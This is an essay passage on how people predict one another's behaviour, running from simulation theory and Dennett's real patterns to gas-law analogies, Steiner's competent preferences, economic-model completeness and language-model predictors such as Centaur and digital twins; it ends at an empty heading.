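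Simulation explains how we can predict things for which we have no rules. The psychologist Paul Harris pointed out that English speakers can usually predict which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical, although few could state the rules. They check whether the sentence sounds wrong to them. A theory of beliefs and desires would be little help, because the listener's reaction does not follow from anything the listener wants. We can use the same method to predict which joke a friend will find funny.

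Simulation also explains why people often assume that others share their knowledge or feelings. If I use my own mind as a model of yours, I have to set aside everything about myself that differs from you, and I may miss some of it.

But some mistakes are evidence against simulation. In the mug experiment described earlier, owners asked for more than twice as much as choosers were willing to give up. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein found in 2000 that buyers underestimate how much owners will ask. If buyers simulated the owner's decision, they should arrive at the owner's price, since they would probably ask that much if the mug were theirs. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols had argued against simulation from a similar failure of prediction in 1992. A defender can reply that imagining owning a mug does not produce the attachment that comes with owning one, so the buyer simulates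 the decision with the wrong information. This is plausible, but it makes simulation difficult to test, because any wrong prediction can be blamed on imagining the situation badly.

Simulation and inverse planning are also compatible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that people use the same mental abilities to plan their own actions and to infer the goals behind someone else's. The neighbour could estimate how likely the woman was to take the main road by asking himself which way he would go. He would still need Bayes' rule, or some rough substitute for it, to infer her goal from that estimate.

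### Habits, traits, roles and norms

In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that much everyday prediction does not involve attributing beliefs and desires. We expect a waiter to bring the menu because that is what waiters do, and we expect drivers to stop at a red light because the rules require it. We may also base predictions on someone's habits or character. On Andrews's view, beliefs and desires matter more when we want to explain unexpected behavior.

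People can predict what someone will do from that person's social role or past behavior, without relying on their beliefs and desires. A customer knows almost nothing about what a particular waiter believes or wants, but can still predict that the waiter will bring a menu. Past behavior can also correct a prediction that desires would get wrong. Suppose a friend sincerely wants to be on time and knows when the film starts, but has always been late before. Judging by her beliefs and desires, she will be punctual, but most of her friends would go by her record and expect her to be late.

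A customer can predict that a waiter will bring the menu just by knowing his role. The customer may also tacitly assume that the waiter wants to keep his job, but that assumption adds nothing to the prediction. If the kitchen catches fire, the waiter's role no longer specifies what he will do next, and his desire to stay alive becomes a better guide. Habits and roles let people predict ordinary behaviour with little effort, but beliefs and desires are more useful when circumstances change.

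People often need both knowledge of someone's habits and inverse planning. The neighbour used the woman's habits to make an initial estimate that she was 80 per cent likely to go to the bakery. Inverse planning only specifies how to revise that estimate after she takes an unusual route.

### Making oneself predictable

All these accounts treat the person as something to predict, like the weather. Victoria McGeer, in "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007), argues that people also use talk of beliefs and desires to regulate themselves and one another. A man who says that he will arrive at seven gives his friends a reason to expect him and gives himself a reason to be on time. If he does not come, they ask for an explanation, and he may apologise. Correcting people who fail to behave as they said they would makes them easier to predict in future.

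Similarly, Dennett noticed that several meals might have satisfied the diner before he ordered his omelette, but he had to name one to get any of them. People who keep their word then acquire an interest in exactly what they asked for. The waiter can now predict very precisely what the diner will accept, partly because ordering made the diner's preference more specific. This fits the evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

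Tadeusz Zawidzki argues in *Mindshaping* (2013) that any action is compatible with indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires, so an observer could never consider them all. In his view, prediction is manageable because people grow up imitating the same role models, learning from the same teachers and enforcing the same norms. This shapes them to think and act alike, so an observer has much less to work out.

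Shared norms explain why prediction is often easier within a community than between communities, and why a broken expectation between people can cause resentment as well as surprise. They are less useful for explaining how we predict creatures that do not share them. A mouse does not try to meet our expectations, yet Dennett mentions that people design better animal traps by considering what the animal knows, wants and fears. Shared norms therefore cannot be the only source of successful prediction, but they may be one reason it works so much better with people.

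### Kasparov and the cost of prediction

In the comments on his post about thermostats, Steiner discussed whether the ordinary model of beliefs and desires has any advantage over the alternatives. One commenter doubted that anyone who modelled a human as a complicated thermostat would predict that the human would write an essay about humans being complicated thermostats, and thought that, in practice, people have to use the intentional stance to predict behaviour that complex.

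As an alternative, Steiner suggested that a model could have psychological parts but no single part that corresponds to "what the person wants". Several parts would together fill the role of desire, and they might reinforce or oppose one another depending on the situation. Such a model could even reproduce what people say about their wants. If it worked well and required less calculation than physics, it would show that we can account for the facts without describing people as agents with desires.

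The commenter replied with the example of Kasparov and a randomly chosen opponent. Someone might model the different parts of their own mind in this way, perhaps by using those same parts, but they could not do this for people much cleverer than themselves. To work out Kasparov's moves, they would have to play chess as well as he does, but the intentional stance lets them predict that he will win without knowing his moves. Predicting people this way often takes far less calculation than they have to do themselves.

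This is also a problem for the simplest form of simulation, since a weak player who imagined being Kasparov would choose weak moves. The commenter accepted that statistics could predict the result too. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should score about one point in a hundred games. But this figure comes from games in which both players were trying to win. If Kasparov has agreed to let a child beat him at a charity event, a prediction based on his rating will be wrong, and an observer who knows he wants to lose can correct it.

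The example is a good argument for predicting people from their aims and abilities rather than from the steps of their reasoning. It is a weaker argument against Steiner's alternative, because a model with several parts would not have to calculate Kasparov's moves either. It could combine an estimate of his skill with his pride, his training, his dislike of losing and his wish to please an audience. In a championship match, all of these make him more likely to win, so "he wants to win" is a convenient summary. At the charity event they conflict, so the summary no longer predicts the result.

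In a comment on jbkjr's post, Steiner argues that observers can form more than one intentional-stance model of the same person, depending on the person, the observer, the environment and the observer's purpose. Someone betting on a championship can treat Kasparov as having one desire, while a friend who wants to know whether he would enjoy a charity event needs to know about several.

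## Why a rough model can predict well: the comparison with the ideal gas law

A model of Kasparov that contains one desire and an estimate of his skill leaves out nearly everything about him, but it correctly predicts that he will beat almost anyone. Steiner compares everyday models of people to the ideal gas law, which leaves out nearly everything about the molecules in a gas. The law is

PV = nRT,

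where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the number of moles (one mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules) and R a constant. To derive it, physicists assume that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false for every real gas.

### Carbon dioxide at different volumes

In 1873, the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation without these two assumptions. For one mole of gas, it is

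P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

The constant b corrects for the space the molecules occupy, and a corrects for their attraction, which reduces the pressure on the walls. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 litres per mole and a is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol². At 350 kelvin, or 77 °C, the two equations give these pressures for one mole:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
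| 25 litres | 1.164 bar | 1.160 bar | 0.3% |
| 1 litre | 29.1 bar | 26.8 bar | 9% |
| 0.2 litres | 145.5 bar | 94.0 bar | 55% |
| 0.065 litres | 448 bar | 442 bar | 1% |

At 25 litres, which is close to ordinary atmospheric pressure, the false assumptions hardly matter. At 0.2 litres, they make the ideal law useless for most purposes. (Rounding a to 3.6 changes the van der Waals figure there from 94 to 95 bar.)

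The agreement in the last row is a coincidence. At 0.065 litres, allowing for the size of the molecules nearly triples the pressure, to about 1,300 bar, and allowing for their attraction lowers it by about 860 bar, so the two corrections almost cancel. Van der Waals's equation is unreliable at such densities, but the example shows how a model can agree with a better one even where both of the simpler model's assumptions are badly wrong.

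### Why most of the detail does not matter

The pressure on a wall comes from so many impacts that differences between individual molecules average out. The random variation in an average of N independent impacts is about 1/√N of the variation in a single impact, which is a thousandth for a million impacts and a trillionth for 10²⁴.

Averaging does not explain why systems with different microscopic rules so often behave alike on a large scale. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied this by asking how much an observer's data would change if someone slightly altered each parameter of a model. They put the answers in a table called the Fisher information matrix, whose entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

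g(i, j) = −Σ P(x) · ∂² log P(x) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ,

where P(x) is the probability that the model produces the data x, and the sum is over all possible data. From this matrix one can rank combinations of parameters by how strongly they affect the data. "Stiff" combinations affect the data strongly, while "sloppy" ones make almost no difference.

In one of their models, particles move along a line of sites. At each step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites in either direction, with probabilities set by seven parameters. All seven matter equally after one step, but after many steps the distribution of the particles depends mainly on three combinations of the parameters, which determine how fast particles appear or vanish, drift to one side and spread out.

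For example, suppose one kind of particle stays put on 20 per cent of steps and otherwise hops one site left or right with equal probability. Another kind stays put on 68 per cent of steps and has an 8 per cent chance each of hopping one site left, one site right, two sites left or two sites right. An observer could easily tell them apart after a single step. But the squared length of a step averages 0.8 for both, so they spread at the same rate. After 100 steps, a particle of either kind has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being back where it started.

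Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that treats a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. The model had 13 parameters, but as they observed a smaller share of the grid, only two combinations of parameters remained important. They report similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside a cell. Measuring the least important combinations they plotted would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important ones.

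The hierarchy appears only when the observations are coarse, and everyday questions about people are usually coarse. The appointment and the timetable largely determine whether the woman going to the dentist will be on a bus by half past eight, but her choice of seat could depend on almost anything.

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of compression. In the first, a coarse description of a system's state predicts its future, as "she wants to be at the dentist's by nine" predicts where someone will go. In the second, many different microscopic systems share one large-scale description because most of their parameters don't affect it. The second kind would explain why the same few words about wants predict people whose brains differ in many details.

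But Machta and colleagues did not model human choice, and they acknowledge that researchers outside physics often cannot systematically derive a coarse model from a detailed one. Unlike a gas, a person is not made up of many similar parts whose differences average out, so if a few wants predict behaviour well, there must be another reason.

Dennett (1991) suggests in *Real Patterns* that a rough model of people can predict well because people are well designed. Evolution and learning favour creatures that act sensibly, so their behaviour follows sensible rules even if no part of the brain contains those rules. Birds' wings likewise conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, because people who did not duck would have fared badly. Such predictions should work less well where neither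 evolution nor experience has corrected people's mistakes.

### Competent preferences

Steiner's equivalent of a gas law is a "competent" preference. A man competently prefers two bananas to one if describing him as an agent with that preference predicts what he does in a wide range of contexts. Another man might tell everyone that he prefers two bananas but change his answer depending on the wording of the question or the order in which he read the arguments for and against bananas. If the supposed preference also doesn't help explain his other preferences, it is incompetent, even if he states it sincerely.

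Steiner suggests measuring the competence of a whole model of a person as bits of predictive usefulness over some period, minus bits of model complexity. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so recording 200 choices between two options takes 200 bits if the observer knows nothing about the person. If the observer knows that the person takes one option a fraction p of the time, an efficient code needs on average only

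H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per choice. Over N choices, the observer therefore saves N × [1 − H(p)] bits compared with treating the choices as coin flips. Suppose that stating the preference, including how often it holds, takes 30 bits:

| Choices that fit the preference, out of 200 | Bits saved | Bits saved minus 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 142.7 | 112.7 |
| 145 | 30.3 | 0.3 |
| 104 | 0.2 | −29.8 |

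The first preference is clearly worth including in a model of the person and the last is not. The break-even point is about 145 choices. But the result depends on the period the model covers, because a preference that holds 52 per cent of the time, like the last one, would save the 30 bits it adds to the model after about 26,000 choices.

Subtracting complexity guards against mistaking luck for a pattern. A 30-bit description picks out one rule from about a billion. If someone tested a billion unrelated rules on 200 coin flips, the best one would probably match about 142 of them and seem to save 26 bits. Subtracting the rule's 30 bits cancels this false gain.

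*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes a more general trade-off, in which one looks for the model M of the data D that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M).

L(D|M) is the length of the data given the model, L(M) is the length of the model, and λ is how much simplicity matters. Steiner's measure corresponds to a λ of 1. The preference that adds 30 bits to the model and saves 143 bits of data would be worth including until λ reached about 4.8. People have a reason to choose a high λ, because they have to remember their models and explain them to others. With a low λ, the result may be "opaque" understanding, the paper's term for a vast model that predicts well but that nobody can easily store or pass on.

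A person can have a competent preference without managing to satisfy it. In answer to a reader, Steiner considered a man who has only ever received one banana at a time. An observer might predict how many bananas the man gets more accurately by supposing he wants one than by supposing he wants two. Steiner said that wanting two can still be the competent preference if it helps explain how the man has reacted to a lifetime of single bananas.

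Competence also differs from importance, since someone may be consistent about bananas and confused about a value they hold dear. Steiner doubts, though, that a preference can matter very much if it is almost useless for predicting the person.

Two competent preferences can conflict and still both help predict the same person, as when someone wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. Steiner calls a competent preference "one-sided" when the evidence for it is overwhelming. In his example, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish the dolphins removed from their pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into small pieces before handing it over. We predict the trainers far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than a pool full of scraps. We can see that the scheme went wrong without having a complete utility function for the trainers.

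In a later discussion, Steiner put the number of such partial models of one person at something like ten thousand, most of them overlapping.

### What the measure leaves undefined

The model that scores highest on bits alone might describe a person entirely in terms of nerves and muscles, with no preferences. Steiner therefore considers only "agent-shaped" models, which describe the person as having goals and choosing actions to reach them. He admits that his definition of this set is "somewhat magical", meaning that it ought to be possible to define the set but he doesn't know how. *Goodhart: Endgame* still lists the search for agent-shaped models among its unsolved problems.

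This gap is serious because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, simplicity barely distinguishes a preference from its opposite. A model in which the man wants one banana and reliably chooses against his wishes would save the same 143 bits, and its description would be only slightly longer. The definition of "agent-shaped" could exclude agents who consistently act against their own aims, but that exclusion would be a normative assumption.

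The measure also needs a list of the actions available to a person. Some physically possible sequence of movements would let Steiner cure cancer, but he does not perform it. If we treated it as one of his options, we might infer that he would rather cancer remained. For now, Steiner relies on common sense to exclude such actions.

Finally, the length of a description depends on the language, as it did in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The banana preference might take 30 bits to state in one language and 60 in another. If including it saves 143 bits elsewhere, the total description is shorter in both languages, but if it saves only 40, the total is shorter only in the first.

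### Testing the comparison

Churchland (1981) compared folk psychology to the gas law in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, forty years before Steiner. One of his examples of a folk-psychological law is that anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, barring confusion, distraction and the like. He compared this to the gas law, which holds except at very high pressure or density. He wanted to show that folk psychology is an ordinary empirical theory. Its laws use logical relations between propositions, but this doesn't make them rules about how people ought to think, just as using arithmetic doesn't make the gas law a rule about how gases ought to behave.

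Exceptions to the gas law are often easier to recognise in advance than exceptions to common-sense psychology. An engineer can measure the pressure before deciding whether to use the gas law. Sometimes we can also tell in advance that a person is likely to be confused, for instance because they have not slept. But often the only sign that someone was distracted is that they failed to draw the obvious conclusion, so counting distraction as an exception protects the psychological law from refutation without helping us predict what people will do.

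Physicists can do better with gases because they can derive the gas law from a theory of molecules, which lets them work out where the law should fail without compressing the gas. The error from ignoring the size of the molecules depends on b/V, and the error from ignoring their attraction depends on a/(RTV). For the carbon dioxide, these ratios are 0.002 and 0.005 at 25 litres, where the ideal law should work well, but 0.21 and 0.63 at 0.2 litres, where it should not.

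Nobody has derived a preference for two bananas from facts about neurons in this way, so an observer has no such ratio for telling when a model of someone's wants is about to fail. This is a reason for caution in unfamiliar conditions, which a later section discusses, but it gives little reason to doubt the model in familiar ones. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662, and people used it successfully long before physicists agreed on why it worked.

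A second difference damages the comparison more. Van der Waals's equation and the ideal law both give a pressure, so we can say that the ideal law's pressure is 55 per cent too high at 0.2 litres. A complete physical account of the man and his bananas would give the movements of his hands. It might show that the model of his preferences mispredicted ten choices out of 200, but it might contain no preferences to compare with the model's. We can therefore measure how badly a model of someone's values predicts behaviour, but we have no similar way to measure how badly it describes the values.

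A believer in True Values could reply that temperature doesn't appear in a list of the positions and speeds of molecules either. Physicists discovered that the temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and neuroscientists might one day discover what a desire is. This is a fair reply, since the absence of such a discovery doesn't show that it is impossible. But physicists already had good reason to think that temperature was a single quantity, because different kinds of thermometer gave closely matching readings. Choosing and pricing are two ways to measure which bet a person prefers, and they often give different results.

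### What predictive success proves

Philosophers who agree that folk psychology predicts well have drawn incompatible conclusions from its success. Jerry Fodor's explanation is the most straightforward. He held that beliefs and desires are real states in the head that cause what people do, and that they are something like sentences the brain stores and manipulates in a language of thought. In his view, the laws of psychology are stated in terms of beliefs and desires, but the mechanisms underlying them are computations, which are described in different terms. Similarly, the gas law is stated in terms of pressure, but the underlying mechanism is molecular collisions.

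Dennett describes Fodor as holding that an orderly process produces people's disorderly behaviour, and that slips and errors of observation partly hide that process. If that is right, scientists could in principle find someone's desires by examining the brain, which would help with the problem of the missing deeper theory. But those desires might still not form a complete utility function, because a brain could store thousands of real desires with gaps and conflicts between them.

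Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues against Fodor's starting point, which is that our everyday understanding of people's actions is a theory about mental states that cause them.

Churchland agrees with Fodor that folk psychology is a theory of inner causes, and he calls its everyday success remarkable, but he thinks the theory is probably false. A false theory can predict well. Someone who believes, as people once did, that the sphere of the heavens turns around the Earth every day could still predict when a star will rise.

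Churchland gives three reasons for rejecting folk psychology. It explains little or nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, creative imagination, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It explains people's behavior little better now than it did in Sophocles' time. It also has no clear connection to the rest of science, whereas physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience support one another. He compares it to alchemy, which attributed the properties of metals to spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur". Alchemists had some control over their materials, but Churchland credits this more to the practical skills they learned as apprentices than to the theory.

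The first part is weak as an objection to everyday prediction. Folk psychology can predict shopping without explaining sleep, just as the gas law can predict pressure without covering magnets. A lack of improvement doesn't show that a model is false either, since the ideal gas law hasn't improved. The comparison with alchemy is more worrying. If much everyday prediction relies on habits and roles, as Andrews argues, then some of the success that people credit to beliefs and desires may come from practical knowledge that would work without them.

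Dennett's position lies between these two. He illustrates it with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, and then changes some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody has found it.

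If the program changes 1 per cent of the dots, the receiver needs to know that the picture consists of bars and which dots are exceptions. By the formula for H(p), listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. With 25 per cent noise, it takes about 730 bits, so using the bars still saves 170 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the bars. With 50 per cent noise, listing the exceptions takes all 900 bits, and by Dennett's standard there is no longer a pattern, even though the program started with the same bars. Steiner's competent preferences pass a similar test, which also requires the description to be agent-shaped.

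The philosopher McAllister identifies economy of description and "projectability" as two criteria in Dennett's account. A pattern is projectable if it carries over to new cases. Projectability matters for preferences because people use preferences to predict future choices. A short rule that fits a man's last 200 choices is of little use if it fails to predict his next 20.

Dennett also describes a case in which the deeper theory is complete and has no place for goals. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. These rules are the game's entire physics. One could build a chess-playing computer from perhaps ten trillion of these cells. Someone who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one,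 instead of calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. The pattern is there even though chess isn't part of the rules. So a complete physics without goals doesn't prove that talk of goals is mistaken.

Dennett argues, against Fodor, that a clear pattern need not come from a clear original. He made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five evenly spaced centres. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random and turned every dot in it to the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program had never printed a bar. Dennett and Churchland both suggest that language has a similar effect on how the mind appears. A person's inner state may be complicated and indefinite, but saying "I want the fish" makes it look precise because words come in separate units.

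Dennett disagrees with Churchland about whether neuroscience will replace folk psychology. He accepts that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict some behaviour that folk psychology treats as noise. But using it might take so much calculation that hardly anyone would think the extra accuracy worthwhile, just as engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate. This explains why people would keep using folk psychology, but it is a weaker reply to the charge that folk psychology is false, since engineers accept that Newton's theory is, strictly speaking, false. Dennett answers that once we know how well we can predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, there is no further question about whether beliefs are real.

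His account implies that two equally competent observers can disagree about the same person, which bears directly on True Values. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Suppose each predicts 190 of her 200 choices correctly, but they fail on different ones. If their descriptions of her are equally long, they are equally competent in Steiner's sense, although they disagree about 20 choices. Each dismisses his own ten failures as noise. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other.

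The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that such rival interpretations were like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett replies that the choice of temperature scale never changes a bet about the weather, but Brown and Jones may bet differently even on whether Ella will take her own life. He holds that both interpretations could describe real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs and desires. Fodor would expect facts about her brain to determine which interpretation is correct. Dennett concedes that examining her brain closely just before she acted would favour whichever observer was about to be right, but he thinks this would settle only that one prediction, since the other observer may be right next time.

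If Dennett is right, predictive success can't establish that a person has one true set of values, because two different sets could predict that person's behavior equally well. But he shows only that such ties are possible. Ella is imaginary, and with a real person, one of the two observers might always turn out to predict better once both had watched for long enough.

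## How accurate predictions of human behaviour are

Brown and Jones each predict 95 per cent of Ella's choices by stipulation. Steiner, however, claims that real people predict each other impressively well, and assessing that claim requires real success rates and something to compare them with. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) that 55 per cent accuracy would be excellent for predicting whether a share price will rise, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

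### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues compare a theory's errors with those of a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and with those of the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. The theory's "completeness" is the share of the gap that it closes:

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an average error on new cases. Suppose a woman accepts 70 of 100 invitations. Someone who always expects her to come is wrong 30 times. A friend who knows her tastes is wrong 15 times, and the best possible use of the same facts would still be wrong 10 times. The friend's predictions are 85 per cent accurate and 75 per cent complete.

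Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicted that each answer would equal the lottery's expected value. The researchers estimated the best possible prediction using a lookup table of the average answer to each lottery. The typical error in the table below is the square root of the average squared error.

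| Method | Average squared error | Typical error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 10.2 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 10.0 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 8.2 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 8.1 | 100% |

The later version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2021), revised the figure for prospect theory to 92 per cent. Expected utility hardly improves on expected value here, but the researchers fitted one utility curve to all the students, so they did not test whether each student had their own utility function.

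Prospect theory predicts almost as well as any theory could from the prizes and probabilities alone, yet its typical error is only about a fifth smaller than the naive rule's. Students gave different answers to the same lottery, and a theory that uses only the lottery must make the same prediction for all of them. A theory can therefore be nearly complete and still predict individuals badly. Similarly, a shop might correctly forecast that a price cut will raise sales by 5 per cent without knowing which customers will buy more.

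Economic models come close to the limit in some other experiments. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several, including choices between gambles with two or three equally likely results, and the average rate of cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

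Completeness also varies with the situation. In the 2019 paper, people chose one of three actions in a game against a stranger, and a simple model predicted that they would take the action that paid best against an opponent choosing at random. In games where this action was much better than the next best, the model was wrong 28 per cent of the time and the lookup table 27 per cent. In games where no action was always worse than another, the model was wrong 49 per cent of the time and the table 41 per cent. This supports Dennett's view that one can predict people by assuming they are sensible, but mainly when one action is clearly the sensible one. When people try to imitate coin tosses, no toss is more sensible than another, and the model tested in the 2021 version captured only 14 per cent of the predictable variation.

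### Restrictiveness

High completeness is less impressive in a theory that could fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility by fitting theories to artificial data. A computer generates random answers to the lotteries, with two constraints: each answer must lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery that is clearly better than another must get a higher answer. A theory's restrictiveness is then

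r = (average error of the theory on random data) / (average error of expected value on the same data).

The value of r runs from 0, for a theory that fits any data, to 1, for a theory that fits random data no better than expected value does. A good theory is both complete and restrictive, meaning that it fits what people do and would not have fitted much else.

In an earlier draft, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) compared four versions of prospect theory on the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved gains:

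| What the researchers could adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curve and two features of the probability weights | 95% | 0.29 |
| Two features of the probability weights | 91% | 0.49 |
| Utility curve and one feature of the probability weights | 84% | 0.43 |
| Utility curve only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory is 71 per cent complete even on random data, so part of its success in predicting real people's behaviour comes from its flexibility. Expected utility theory rules out much more, including much of what people do.

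Simple theories have an advantage in predicting the behaviour of new groups of people. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods. Within a single group of subjects, the machine-learning methods usually predicted slightly better. The researchers also tested each method on groups it had not learned from, and measured its error as a multiple of a benchmark for the new group. The middle 90 per cent of these multiples ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This is some evidence for Steiner's view that a rough rule can be dependable without being the most accurate description.

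### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Fifty lotteries are a narrow test. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). An earlier dataset, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), contained 694,500 decisions but only 270 different problems.

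Peterson and colleagues did not assume a formula for each theory. They trained neural networks to find the version that best predicted how often people chose each gamble. In the case of expected utility, for example, the network could learn any utility function for money but had to use the true probabilities. The researchers then tested the theories on problems outside the training data and counted how often each theory picked the gamble that most people chose:

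| Theory | What it could learn | Correct about the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A utility function and probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions, two sets of probability weights, and when to use each | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Any relation between the two gambles and people's choices | 84.81% |

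A single utility function does well on accuracy, given that guessing at random would be right half the time. It can do so despite its low completeness in Zurich because accuracy includes success on easy problems, while completeness measures only improvement over expected value. The most accurate theories, however, let the value of one gamble depend on the other, which a utility function for outcomes does not allow.

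The mixture of theories resembles Steiner's picture of many partial models that each work under certain conditions. Which of its two utility functions it uses depends mainly on the highest and lowest possible outcomes and how much the outcomes vary. The mixture also predicted individuals slightly better than prospect theory, with an average squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063. But most of the results concern majorities. If 60 per cent of people choose a gamble, a theory that correctly predicts the majority choice is still wrong about 40 per cent of the people.

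Random answering may also explain part of the difference between the theories. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examined problems in which one gamble was clearly better than the other. Choices in Peterson and colleagues' online data were closer to fifty-fifty than expected, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to more random answering. The most flexible networks may therefore have learned patterns caused by careless answering as well as by preferences.

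In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

### Centaur

All these models cover one kind of decision. Centaur, a language model with no explicit utility function, predicts choices in many kinds of psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

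The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their results imply that it gave a typical probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. The figure was 57 per cent for theories designed for the experiments and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised theories in all but one experiment.

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments outside its training data. In one, participants chose among three options, while the training data contained only versions of the task with two options or more than three. Centaur gave their choices a typical probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a specialised theory. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had excluded all experiments on logical reasoning from the training data.

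Centaur predicts human choices across many tasks without anyone having written down what people value. This does not show that people lack a utility function, because training could have produced something equivalent to one inside the network.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. This is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, but a weaker criticism of its predictions, since flexibility alone would not make them accurate for new people and new experiments. However, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur can behave very unlike people, recalling up to 256 digits in a memory test where people usually manage about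 seven. Its accuracy on tasks like those in its training data therefore does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

### Simulating particular people

Centaur can use a participant's earlier choices in an experiment to predict the next one. It is harder to predict how a particular person will answer questions on a different subject. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

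People do not always give the same answers twice, so a perfect score is an unfair standard. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by each participant's accuracy in repeating their own answers two weeks later. In the first version of the study, the model matched about 69 per cent of answers to a survey of social attitudes, while participants matched about 81 per cent of their own, giving a normalised accuracy of about 0.85. This was encouraging, but a long interview may already contain some of the answers, and the current version of the study screens the survey questions for overlap with the interview.

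Researchers call a simulation of this kind a "digital twin". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset for building them, in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, or about 88 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested, such as people answering differently when a question is reworded.

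These scores do not show how much the twins captured about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with simpler alternatives:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Random guessing | 0.629 |

The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. Accuracy here depends on the distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale. Someone who knew nothing about the respondents could score 0.75 by always guessing the midpoint, if the real answers were spread evenly over the scale. The earlier answers were more useful for predicting how people differed, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only about 0.2.

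Newer language models may do better, but so far the twins' success seems to come mostly from what people have in common. That supports Steiner's claim that human behaviour has many useful regularities, but it gives little support to the idea that an observer can easily work out how one person's values differ from other people's.

### How well people predict one another

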